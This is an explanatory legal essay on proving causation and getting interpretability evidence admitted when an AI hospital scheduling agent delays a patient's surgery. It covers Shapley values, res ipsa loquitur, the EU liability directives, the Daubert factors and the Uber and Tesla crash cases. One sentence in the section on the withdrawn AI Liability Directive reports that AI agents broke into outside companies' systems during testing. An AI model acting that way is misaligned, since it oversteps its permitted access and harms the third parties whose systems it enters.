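A developer that ignored a known fault is still not liable for a patient's death if the patient would have died anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to a casualty department after drinking tea that made him vomit. The doctor on duty sent word, without seeing him, that he should go home and call his own doctor. The man died of arsenic poisoning hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the man's widow lost because the hospital could not have given him an antidote in time.

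The family of the cardiac patient therefore needs medical evidence that prompt surgery would probably have saved him, which no analysis of a model can supply. If the doctors agree that it would have, the family must then show that the developer's carelessness caused the delay.

### Two causal links

The first link connects a mechanism inside the model to its output. Here, the agent's reliance on missed appointments led to the low score. The second connects the developer's careless act to that mechanism. If the developer had tested the agent properly, the agent would not have been penalising missed appointments when it scored this patient.

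Interpretability mostly addresses the first link. An engineer could trace every step from the patient's file to the score and still not know what a careful developer would have done differently. Even training-data attribution does not show whether a reasonable developer would have chosen different records.

An expert can easily explain an AI system without addressing the specific facts that a claimant has to prove. Dela Cruz (2022), in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*, summarises a paper by Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Snoswell on this problem. They argue that an explanation should fit those facts, and they match explanation techniques to the elements of claims for misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products. On their approach, the family would ask its expert why the agent ranked the patient so low, but also whether he would have had surgery without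 the missed appointments, and whether he would have had it if the developer had taken proper care.

### The but-for test and the patient's score

The analyst's earlier tests answer the first of those questions. The real file, with both the missed appointments and the transfer from another clinic, scored 20. If the hospital operated promptly on anyone who scored 60 or more, the missed appointments are a but-for cause of the delay, because without them the patient would have scored 70 and had the operation. The transfer is not a but-for cause, because without it he would have scored 50 and still waited.

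Yet the transfer had a Shapley value of −20, a third of the total drop. An expert who told a jury that the transfer was responsible for a third of the low score would have done the arithmetic correctly and badly misled them about causation. The Shapley calculation divides up a number without considering what the hospital did with it. If the hospital had used a different cut-off, the Shapley values would be the same, but the legal answer could change:

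| Score needed for prompt surgery | Without the missed appointments (70) | Without the transfer (50) | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Surgery | Surgery | Both entries |
| 60 | Surgery | Delay | The missed appointments |
| 75 | Delay | Delay | Neither entry |

With a cut-off of 45, the transfer and the missed appointments are both but-for causes. The transfer's Shapley value is only half as large, but the but-for test does not measure how much each cause contributed.

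### When either cause would have been enough

In the last row of the table, the cut-off is 75 and either entry alone would have delayed the surgery. Removing just one would not have prevented the delay, so neither appears to have caused it. This result is absurd, because a patient with neither entry would have scored 80 and gone straight to surgery.

American courts dealt with this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* likewise treats each of two sufficient causes as a factual cause.

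This rule would matter to the family if different defendants were at fault for the two entries. Suppose the developer was careless about the penalty for missed appointments, and a hospital clerk recorded a transfer that never happened. Without the rule, each defendant could avoid liability by blaming the other. If the developer should have removed both penalties, no special rule is needed, because the patient would have scored 80 without them.

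Shapley values are more useful here because they give both entries a share, so the analyst can see that neither should be dismissed. But an expert could show the court the same thing more plainly by reporting the scores with each entry removed separately and with both removed together.

### Whether proper care would have prevented the delay

A careful developer would have changed how the agent treated everyone, so deleting an entry from one file does not show what would have happened if the developer had been careful. The developer might have retrained the agent without records of missed appointments, and the new version might have relied on distance from the hospital instead and given this patient a 55. Or, if the hospital had only a few operating theatres, the repair might have moved other patients up the list as well and left him waiting.

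The family's expert could test this by repairing a copy of the agent and using it to score that day's whole list. Interpretability could make the experiment easier. If researchers had found the part of the network that carries the penalty, they could suppress it in the copy without training a new model. The result would be evidence about the second link if the developer could have made a similar repair at the time.

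The family must also show that the developer would have found the fault. Civil courts in America and England normally ask whether something is more likely than not. Suppose there was a 70% chance that proper testing would have revealed the penalty, a 90% chance that the developer would then have repaired it, and an 80% chance that the repair would have reached the hospital in time. The chance that care would have prevented the delay is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 50.4%, so the family narrowly wins. If testing had only a 60% chance of revealing the penalty, the figure falls to 43% and the family loses.

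As a result, a precaution can be legally required even though skipping it never leads to a successful claim. In the earlier example, the $200,000 audit that found half of all faults became worthwhile once three hospitals used the agent, so a developer that refused it would be in breach. But a family could not show that the audit would probably have found the fault that killed their relative unless that fault was easier than average to find. The developer could therefore save the $200,000 and pay damages to almost no one.

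Some American courts have relaxed the test in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung condition after a naval hospital wrongly told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The Second Circuit reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the risk of a certain harm, and that harm then happens, a court can infer that the negligence caused it. Under this reasoning, a developer that skipped an audit might have to produce evidence that the audit would have missed the fault. This seems fair, since the developer's choice to skip the audit is the reason nobody knows what it would have found.

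### The Tempe crash

Ordinary records can prove both links without anyone looking inside a neural network. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), drew on data the car had recorded. The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

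Fortune (2019) reported that the system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. Its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted by Streetsblog (2019). The system determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that it could neither stop in time nor steer around her, and it sounded an alarm a second later.

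This is enough to establish the first link. Investigators could see that a network had mistaken a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle and that the car kept going, so they did not need to know why the network made the mistake.

Evidence of the second link came from Uber's engineering decisions. Uber had designed its system not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the human operator to do so. It had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Few claimants will have such direct evidence of what a precaution would have achieved.

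The operator had been looking down at her phone. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor, but a crash can have several but-for causes. Herzberg would probably have lived if either the operator had watched the road or Uber had left Volvo's braking on. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court decided how to divide the responsibility.

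### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury divided responsibility in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In April 2019, George McGee was reaching for a dropped phone when his Model S drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had not warned them properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator.

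The claimants nearly went to trial without some of their best evidence. Tesla had told their lawyers that it could not find important data from the crash. An expert they hired then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers soon after the collision. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The data helped the claimants show what the car's sensors had detected before it crashed.

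In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The 33% is the share of responsibility the jury assigned to Tesla, which it could do only after finding that Tesla's product was a cause of the crash. It is not an attribution score, because jurors did not get it by measuring anything in the car's software. It also does not mean there was a one-in-three chance that Tesla caused the crash.

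Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, says there is no legal basis for punishing the company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

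Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, considers the case important because jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and compared its marketing with what Autopilot did. The jurors did not need to know how Autopilot's neural networks worked. The hospital's records may be less helpful. A log with only the patient's file and a score of 20 would not show which entry affected the score, and the family would need to have the agent rerun to find out.

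### Accidents that imply negligence

Sometimes a claimant can reach a jury without showing exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past, who had no idea why it fell. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the defendant to show otherwise. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In most American states it lets jurors infer negligence but does not force them to.

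Ramakrishnan compares two American versions of the rule. The older one requires that the defendant had exclusive control over the thing that caused the injury. The newer one requires that the accident be of a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version for AI, since careful and careless developers can have equal control over their models.

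The older version would be particularly awkward to apply in the hospital case, where the developer trained the agent but the hospital supplied the files and chose the cut-off. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him use the rule against all the doctors and nurses who had been responsible for him while he was unconscious. The family could argue that it knows as little as he did about what caused the harm, but other courts have been reluctant to extend *Ybarra* to defendants who were not working together.

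The newer version depends on how often careful developers' products fail in the same way. Suppose one developer in five is careless, and a careless developer's agent makes a certain error three times as often as a careful developer's. Careless developers then account for only three of every seven such errors, or 43%. But if basic testing would catch the error, careless developers' agents might make it fifty times as often, which would raise their share to 93%.

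An explanation of the model could show which kind of error this was, so the developer may want to present one even when the family does not need it.

The malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes would make these cases more predictable. In many states, an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect for a product liability case to go to a jury. The doctrine would extend this rule to negligence. Jurors could still decide that the developer had been careful. The family would also have to prove that the malfunction caused the death, but they could do that with the agent's scores and the hospital's cut-off, without any study of the network.

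### The new European presumptions

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will make it easier for claimants to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Claimants must still prove all three, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The directive replaces the 1985 one, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025).

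Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The law firm Freshfields points out that courts can also order disclosure from claimants. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

Article 10 allows the court to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. In the hospital case it would work like this:

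| What the family establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the death | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and the death is typical of that defect | The defect caused the death |
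| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says it is not yet clear whether a minor failure to disclose will trigger the first one or whether the missing information must be important.

If the court accepted that giving a critical cardiac patient a low priority was an obvious malfunction, it would presume that the agent was defective. Death from delayed surgery is a typical result of such a defect, so the court would probably presume causation too. The family could win even if nobody found out about the missed appointments. The developer might reply that a low ranking is a mistaken judgement and not an obvious malfunction, and the family would then have to rely on another presumption.

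The directive also makes the opacity defence hard to use. Its recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. They add that a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If courts apply this to software, proof against one copy of the agent could help patients at every hospital that used the same version.

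Under these rules opacity can hurt the developer, because a European developer that faces a presumption has to disprove a defect or a causal link, which is difficult if it cannot explain its model. An American developer may benefit when nobody can explain its model, because the family has the burden of proof. Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that EU disclosure rules mainly produce evidence of whether a company complied with technical standards, and that a fair trial also requires an explanation of the harmful output itself, so that the parties can debate what caused it.

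A developer may have no such explanation to disclose. The recitals extend disclosure to new documents that a defendant can create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A new study of the agent's internals would take much more work, and a court might well decide that the directive does not require one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new rules apply to manufacturers and some other companies that supply products, but not to a hospital that only uses a product. They also do not cover some common kinds of harm, such as discrimination against a job applicant. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault, including a claim against the hospital.

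That proposal dealt with the second causal link. The claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the AI system's output led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault influenced the output, provided that this was probable. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) argued that a lighter burden of proof would let courts give weight to imperfect evidence, including explanations of opaque algorithms.

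Under the proposal, the presumption would not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) predicted that companies would therefore spend heavily on making their models explainable, to shift the burden back to claimants, even if this did not make the models safer.

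In a European Parliament debate on AI liability in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal of the proposal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring it back, Stanciuc reports. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that some members see gaps in the law after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

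Dickinson (2026) doubts that AI needs its own liability rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that general tort law can already handle new technologies, and that special statutes tend to protect established companies and go out of date. The abandoned exception illustrates the risk of going out of date, because what an expert can reasonably explain about a model changes from year to year. The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* suggests that judges can also make the second link easier to prove without a statute. But a claimant has to find a court willing to do so, whereas a directive would apply in every member state.

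### Whether better explanations could hurt claimants

Interpretability could weaken some of this help, because the last presumption in Article 10 is for claimants who face excessive difficulties. As interpretability tools improve, developers will argue that an expert could explain the model and that the family should have hired one.

The family has a reasonable answer under the directive. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, claimants must argue that they face excessive difficulties, but they need not prove it or explain how an AI system works. Courts will consider the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the chain of causes. A published method that has worked on other models does not make this agent easy to explain, especially if two experts could use it and reach different conclusions.

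Courts should also consider cost when deciding whether proof is excessively difficult. If an analysis costs €150,000, a family with a €600,000 claim might reasonably pay for it, but a patient with a €40,000 claim could not. If a court decided that proof was no longer excessively difficult because the analysis existed, the patient would lose the presumption and gain nothing in return. Courts should therefore consider what the particular claimant could realistically prove with the evidence the defendant has disclosed, not just what researchers have shown to be possible. Losing the presumption is only a small hardship if a reliable explanation is cheap and available to both sides.

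The other presumptions do not depend on the difficulty of proof. A developer that withholds evidence or sells a product with an obvious malfunction would face a presumption of defect even if interpretability were perfect. In America, some courts do not allow *res ipsa loquitur* when the evidence fully explains an accident, since jurors then have nothing to infer. In those courts, a family whose expert fully explains the fault would have to show that carelessness caused it.

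### Access to the model

A family that cannot get access to the agent cannot use even a cheap and reliable method. How much access the family needs depends on what it has to prove. The but-for test on the patient's file requires only the original input and the version of the agent that scored the file. A judge could order the developer to run the agent on the four versions of the file while both sides' experts watched, which would reveal very little about how the agent was built. The developer's trade-secret objections are stronger when an expert needs the model's parameters or training data, though a court can often address them by allowing only named experts to see the material in a secure room.

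An Australian case shows that an expert can give useful evidence about an algorithm without full access to it. The country's consumer regulator sued the hotel-booking company Trivago for misleading customers about how its algorithm chose the top offer. According to *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock, 2022), the court set rules to protect Trivago's intellectual property, and both sides called experts. The regulator's expert did not have full access to the system but produced compelling evidence that the algorithm did not consistently favour the best price. In April 2022 the court fined Trivago A$44.7 million.

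Snoswell and his co-authors warn that such work requires deep technical expertise and will probably be expensive. A regulator has public money, but a bereaved family may have to find a law firm willing to take the financial risk. In Australia, a losing claimant may also have to pay the other side's legal costs. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed twenty people with experience of public interest litigation and technology policy in Australia. They concluded in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* that lawsuits over automated decisions need better funding and more transparency to be effective.

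Claimants can sometimes share the cost through a class action. Fraser and Stardust describe the one over Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. Tribunal decisions and official reports had failed to stop the scheme, but the class action ended in a settlement in which the Australian government agreed to repay more than A$751 million. The settlement set no binding precedent. Families at several hospitals could similarly share the cost of one analysis of the scheduling agent, although each would have to prove that the fault had changed its own relative's score.

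A plaintiff who can afford an expert may still not find one willing to testify. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the people best able to testify about advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. Independent testing organisations rely on developers to give them access to new models voluntarily, so they have good reason not to testify against those developers.

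The family might get everything it asked for and still struggle to prove its case. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its documentation, training data and logs, and found that an expert would still have great difficulty proving fault or a defect. Researchers have better tools now than in 2022, but they would still need the version of the agent that scored the patient. The family's lawyers should therefore first ask the developer to preserve that version.

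## Explanations as expert evidence in court

Even if the family gets the right version of the agent and their expert finds a clear answer, the jury may never hear it. In American courts, the judge first decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. If it is, the jurors decide how much weight to give it.

The judge in the hospital case would examine the expert's method of explaining the agent, not the agent itself. The family has to show that its expert had a reliable way to find out what the agent did. It doesn't have to show that the agent is reliable, since its case is that the agent was unreliable.

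As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether evidence from mechanistic interpretability is admissible. The best guides are the general rules on experts and how judges have treated other new sciences.

### From *Frye* to Rule 702

The oldest American test for admitting new scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify that his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court in Washington refused because this method of lie detection had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania are among the states that still use the general acceptance test.

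Federal courts and most states now follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable and suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards control how people use it
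- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

The evidence must also fit the case, meaning that it helps to answer a question the jury has to decide.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed his illness on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

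*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) required judges to screen the testimony of engineers and other technical experts for reliability, as they already did for scientists. An old, worn and badly patched tyre had burst, killing a passenger, and an expert who examined it by sight and touch blamed a manufacturing defect. The court accepted that experts can learn from examining tyres, but doubted that this expert's method could show why a tyre in that condition had failed.

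Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the main requirements for expert testimony, which must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that many courts had left weaknesses on these points for the jury to consider. Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. IADC's *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702*, a guide from an association of defence lawyers, says the amendment also guards against experts who overstate their conclusions.

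### The *Daubert* factors and four kinds of explanation

The family's expert might offer an input attribution, a circuit, a training-data attribution or the agent's own account of its decision. They differ a good deal on the *Daubert* factors:

| Factor | Input attribution | Circuit found by intervention | Training-data attribution | Model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Edit the file and rerun the model | Change the circuit and rerun the model | Retrain without the examples, at high cost | Only by using other methods |
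| Peer review | Extensive | Extensive, often on small models | Moderate | Growing, and often critical |
| Error rate | Measurable for each model | Unknown for commercial products | Unknown for commercial products | Varies by model and task |
| Standards | Many versions, no agreed choice | Proposals only | None agreed | None agreed |
| Acceptance | Wide, but not for every claim | As a research method | As a research method | Low as proof of what the model computed |

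### Testimony about the patient's file

The family's simplest and best evidence would be expert testimony that deleting the missed appointments from this patient's file raises the agent's score from 20 to 70. The developer's expert could repeat the test in minutes. The result also bears on the legal question, because the hospital's cut-off shows whether a score of 70 would have led to prompt surgery.

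Many agents give different answers to the same input, so an expert should run each version of the file several hundred times and report all the results. If the patient reached the cut-off in 4% of runs with the entry for missed appointments and 93% without it, the jury could see how much the entry mattered and how much doubt remains. The expert should also check that the edited file makes sense. If a referral letter elsewhere in the file mentions the missed appointments, deleting only the entry creates a contradiction, and the agent might be reacting to that.

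A Shapley value would be harder to get admitted as proof of causation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) recommends SHAP as the main source of evidence for risk management and performance monitoring under the EU's AI Act, and recommendations like this help to show that the method is accepted. But a company can monitor its product without establishing what would have happened to one patient. The developer's lawyer could also cite the proof that such scores may predict a model's response to a change no better than guessing. A sensible judge might let the expert report the scores but not say that an entry caused a certain share of the delay.

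### Testimony about a circuit

Circuits do well on *Daubert*'s first factor, testability. Under the definition in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid mechanistic explanation must make predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. But two competent experts may find different circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this would matter. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a standard task in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Mahale kept the same software and varied seven choices an analyst must make, taking every option from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator.

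Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers. Fixing the most influential choice reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

A jury would care which part of the input mattered, not which layers were involved. Even Mahale's simplest statement of this, written for a person affected by a decision, differed in 39.5% of pairs. The circuits agreed with each other more than random selections of the same size did, so they contained real information. The study covers only one small model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial agent. But the developer's lawyer would still ask the family's expert how many other settings would have given a different answer.

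The expert could prepare for that question by running the analysis under every reasonable combination of settings and reporting how often the missed appointments appeared. If they appeared in 95% of the results, that figure would give the judge a reason to trust the finding.

Today, a court could probably admit the limited claim that suppressing a particular part of the agent raised this patient's score by 45 points and that suppressing other parts of the same size did not. The developer could check that result. If the expert claimed to have found the one true mechanism, the gap between data and opinion would be like the one in *Joiner*. *Position* (2026), which audited ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and an expert witness should do the same.

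Agreed standards would also help judges assess expert explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits, because these claims can mislead if researchers omit important validity checks. Until the field adopts something similar, a judge has no professional standard to compare an expert's work against.

### Testimony about the training data

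An influence function is more useful for finding training examples to investigate than for proving what caused a fault. In 2022, Bae and colleagues reported that its estimates for neural networks often differ from the actual effect of removing an example and retraining the model. An expert who relied on it to testify that forty old records caused the penalty would be overstating the evidence.

Researchers can validate these estimates by training many copies of a model on random halves of the data, then checking how well the estimates predict the differences between the copies. That would cost far too much for a large commercial model. But if the developer adapted a supplier's model using hospital records, it could repeat only the adaptation. The expert could ask the developer to do so without the records from the clinic whose clerks moved patients down the list after missed appointments.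 The developer would need to do this several times because training involves some randomness. If the penalty disappeared every time, the family could present the result as direct experimental evidence, and the expert would have used the influence function only to choose which records to remove.

### Testimony about the agent's own words

The agent's log may show that the staff had a warning, but a court would need much more before accepting the log as proof of why the agent ranked the patient so low.

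*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets out what an experiment would have to show before a model's report about itself could count as evidence. Researchers must identify the internal state without relying on the report, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same and see whether the report changes too. The paper cites early results of this kind. Even a successful experiment would show only that the agent can report that state, so the expert would still have to prove that the state affected the ranking.

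### Brain scans as lie detectors

*United States v. Semrau* (2012) shows that a method that works in the laboratory can fail in court. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud, hired a company that used brain scans to detect lies. Its expert would have testified that Semrau was generally truthful when he denied intending to cheat. Laboratory studies had reported that the method was around 90% accurate.

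But the volunteers in those studies had mostly lied about trivial things because researchers told them to, and nobody knew how often the method failed when someone had a serious reason to lie. One of Semrau's three scans suggested he was being deceptive, which the expert attributed to tiredness. The expert also admitted he could not say whether any single answer was true. The Sixth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence.

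The developer could make a similar objection to an interpretability tool that researchers had tested only on faults they had planted, since tools seem to find natural faults less easily than planted ones. The family's expert would also have trouble if the tool revealed a general tendency but could not explain this patient's score.

The comparison no longer holds when the expert can intervene. Semrau's examiners could measure brain activity that tends to accompany lying, but they could not change it and see whether his answer changed. An expert with a copy of the scheduling agent can change its activations and see whether its answer changes. *Semrau* is therefore a good reason to exclude testimony based only on finding a concept in the agent's activations, but a much weaker reason to exclude testimony based on an experiment on the agent.

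### DNA software and the limits of validation

Courts have more experience with software that analyses mixed DNA samples. The software calculates how much more likely the sample would be if it contained a suspect's DNA than if it did not. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of one such program, TrueAllele, to let the defence's experts examine its source code under a protective order. In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze contrasts this ruling with earlier decisions in California and Pennsylvania, where courts refused to order such access.

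The family could cite *Pickett* when it asks for access to the agent, but source code would help it much less than it would help the defendant in that case. A programmer could find a mistake in TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code, but the agent's flaw is in its parameters, so the family needs those and a working copy of the agent. *Pickett* may also carry less weight because it was a murder case, and judges may be less willing to order disclosure when a defendant's liberty is not at stake.

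In a 2016 report on forensic evidence, President Obama's science advisers first asked whether studies show that a method is accurate and that different people get the same results with it. They then asked whether the expert applied it properly in the case, under conditions the studies had covered. For example, they accepted DNA software for mixtures of up to three people, but only if the person with the smallest share had contributed at least 20% of the DNA.

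*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) tested that limit, because the suspect's share was about 7%. The trial judge excluded the evidence, but the Sixth Circuit reversed, noting the software's published testing and wide acceptance. Afroze objects that the court did not require separate error rates for samples of different complexity.

The same objection applies to interpretability. A tool that finds 90% of faults in a small model that reads short questions might find far fewer in an agent that reads forty-page patient files.

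Forensic laboratories can use the same procedure thousands of times on samples from known people. AI developers replace their models so often that a product might be obsolete before anyone had published an error rate for it. Experts may therefore have to validate their methods during the lawsuit. A neutral engineer could make ten copies of the scheduling agent and train five of them to penalise some other irrelevant entry, such as a patient's preferred day for appointments. The family's expert would then examine all ten without knowing which five had been changed, and should not testify if they failed this test.

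### General and specific causation

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts ask whether the substance can cause the disease at all (general causation) and whether it caused this claimant's illness (specific causation). Courts can spend years on the first question. Mealey's (2026) reports that the Second Circuit revived claims that taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy causes autism or ADHD, after a lower court excluded the parents' experts on general causation.

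In the hospital case, the general question is whether missed appointments can lower the agent's scores, and the specific question is whether they lowered this patient's score. The specific question is usually harder in medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. It may be the easier of the two for software, since an expert can delete the record of missed appointments from the patient's file and rerun the agent.

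If the hospital has lost the file, the family would be back in the position of someone injured by a drug. Suppose the agent ranks 30 of every 1,000 heart patients dangerously low when they have not missed appointments, and 90 of every 1,000 otherwise similar patients when they have. The relative risk (RR) is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. The share of the low rankings among the second group that would not have happened without the missed appointments is about

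(RR − 1) / RR = (3 − 1) / 3 = 67%.

On these figures, the missed appointments more likely than not caused any one patient's low ranking. The share of low rankings they caused exceeds half only if the relative risk is above 2, and some courts have excluded experts in drug cases when their studies did not show a doubling of the risk. The family's expert could produce such figures with invented patients who differ only in their missed appointments. Epidemiologists usually have to compare real groups that may differ in other ways.

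### The *Reference Manual*'s advice to judges

Federal judges often consult the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), though it does not bind them. Its fourth edition has a new chapter on AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025). When Baker and Hobart wrote the chapter, they knew of no court that had applied the *Daubert* factors to AI. They expect judges to examine each system and each use separately, so a single leading case is unlikely to settle admissibility as it did for ordinary DNA analysis.

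One of the chapter's examples closely resembles the hospital case. Computer scientists at Stanford built a system that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays better than doctors did. Other scientists discovered that it was also using marks at the edge of the image that showed the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines on sicker patients, so the system raised its score when the machine was portable. Baker and Hobart present this as an argument for peer review. They doubt that a review can be credible if the reviewers cannot see the algorithm, its parameters and its data. They are also sceptical of companies that cite trade secrets to avoid disclosure, since judges can issue protective orders.

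The chapter is mainly about AI outputs that a party wants the jury to believe, such as a facial recognition match. It is less useful when the AI system itself failed and the evidence is an explanation of that failure. Its questions about error rates would then apply to the interpretability method. A judge would ask how often the method attributes a failure to a factor that didn't cause it, which is a different question from how often the scheduling agent ranks patients correctly.

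Judges may get few chances to answer such questions, because a party with doubtful evidence can withdraw it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a murder case in which prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots, seemingly to avoid a ruling that would have affected the system's use elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly avoid a precedent by settling.

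### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it is less clear which rule applies when a party presents an AI system's conclusion without an expert. In 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 that would have applied the same reliability requirements to such "machine-generated" evidence. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

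Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed rule addressed a speculative problem. Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that courts already allow AI evidence without an expert.

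In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and wrote a new draft for further study. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. Its explanatory note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

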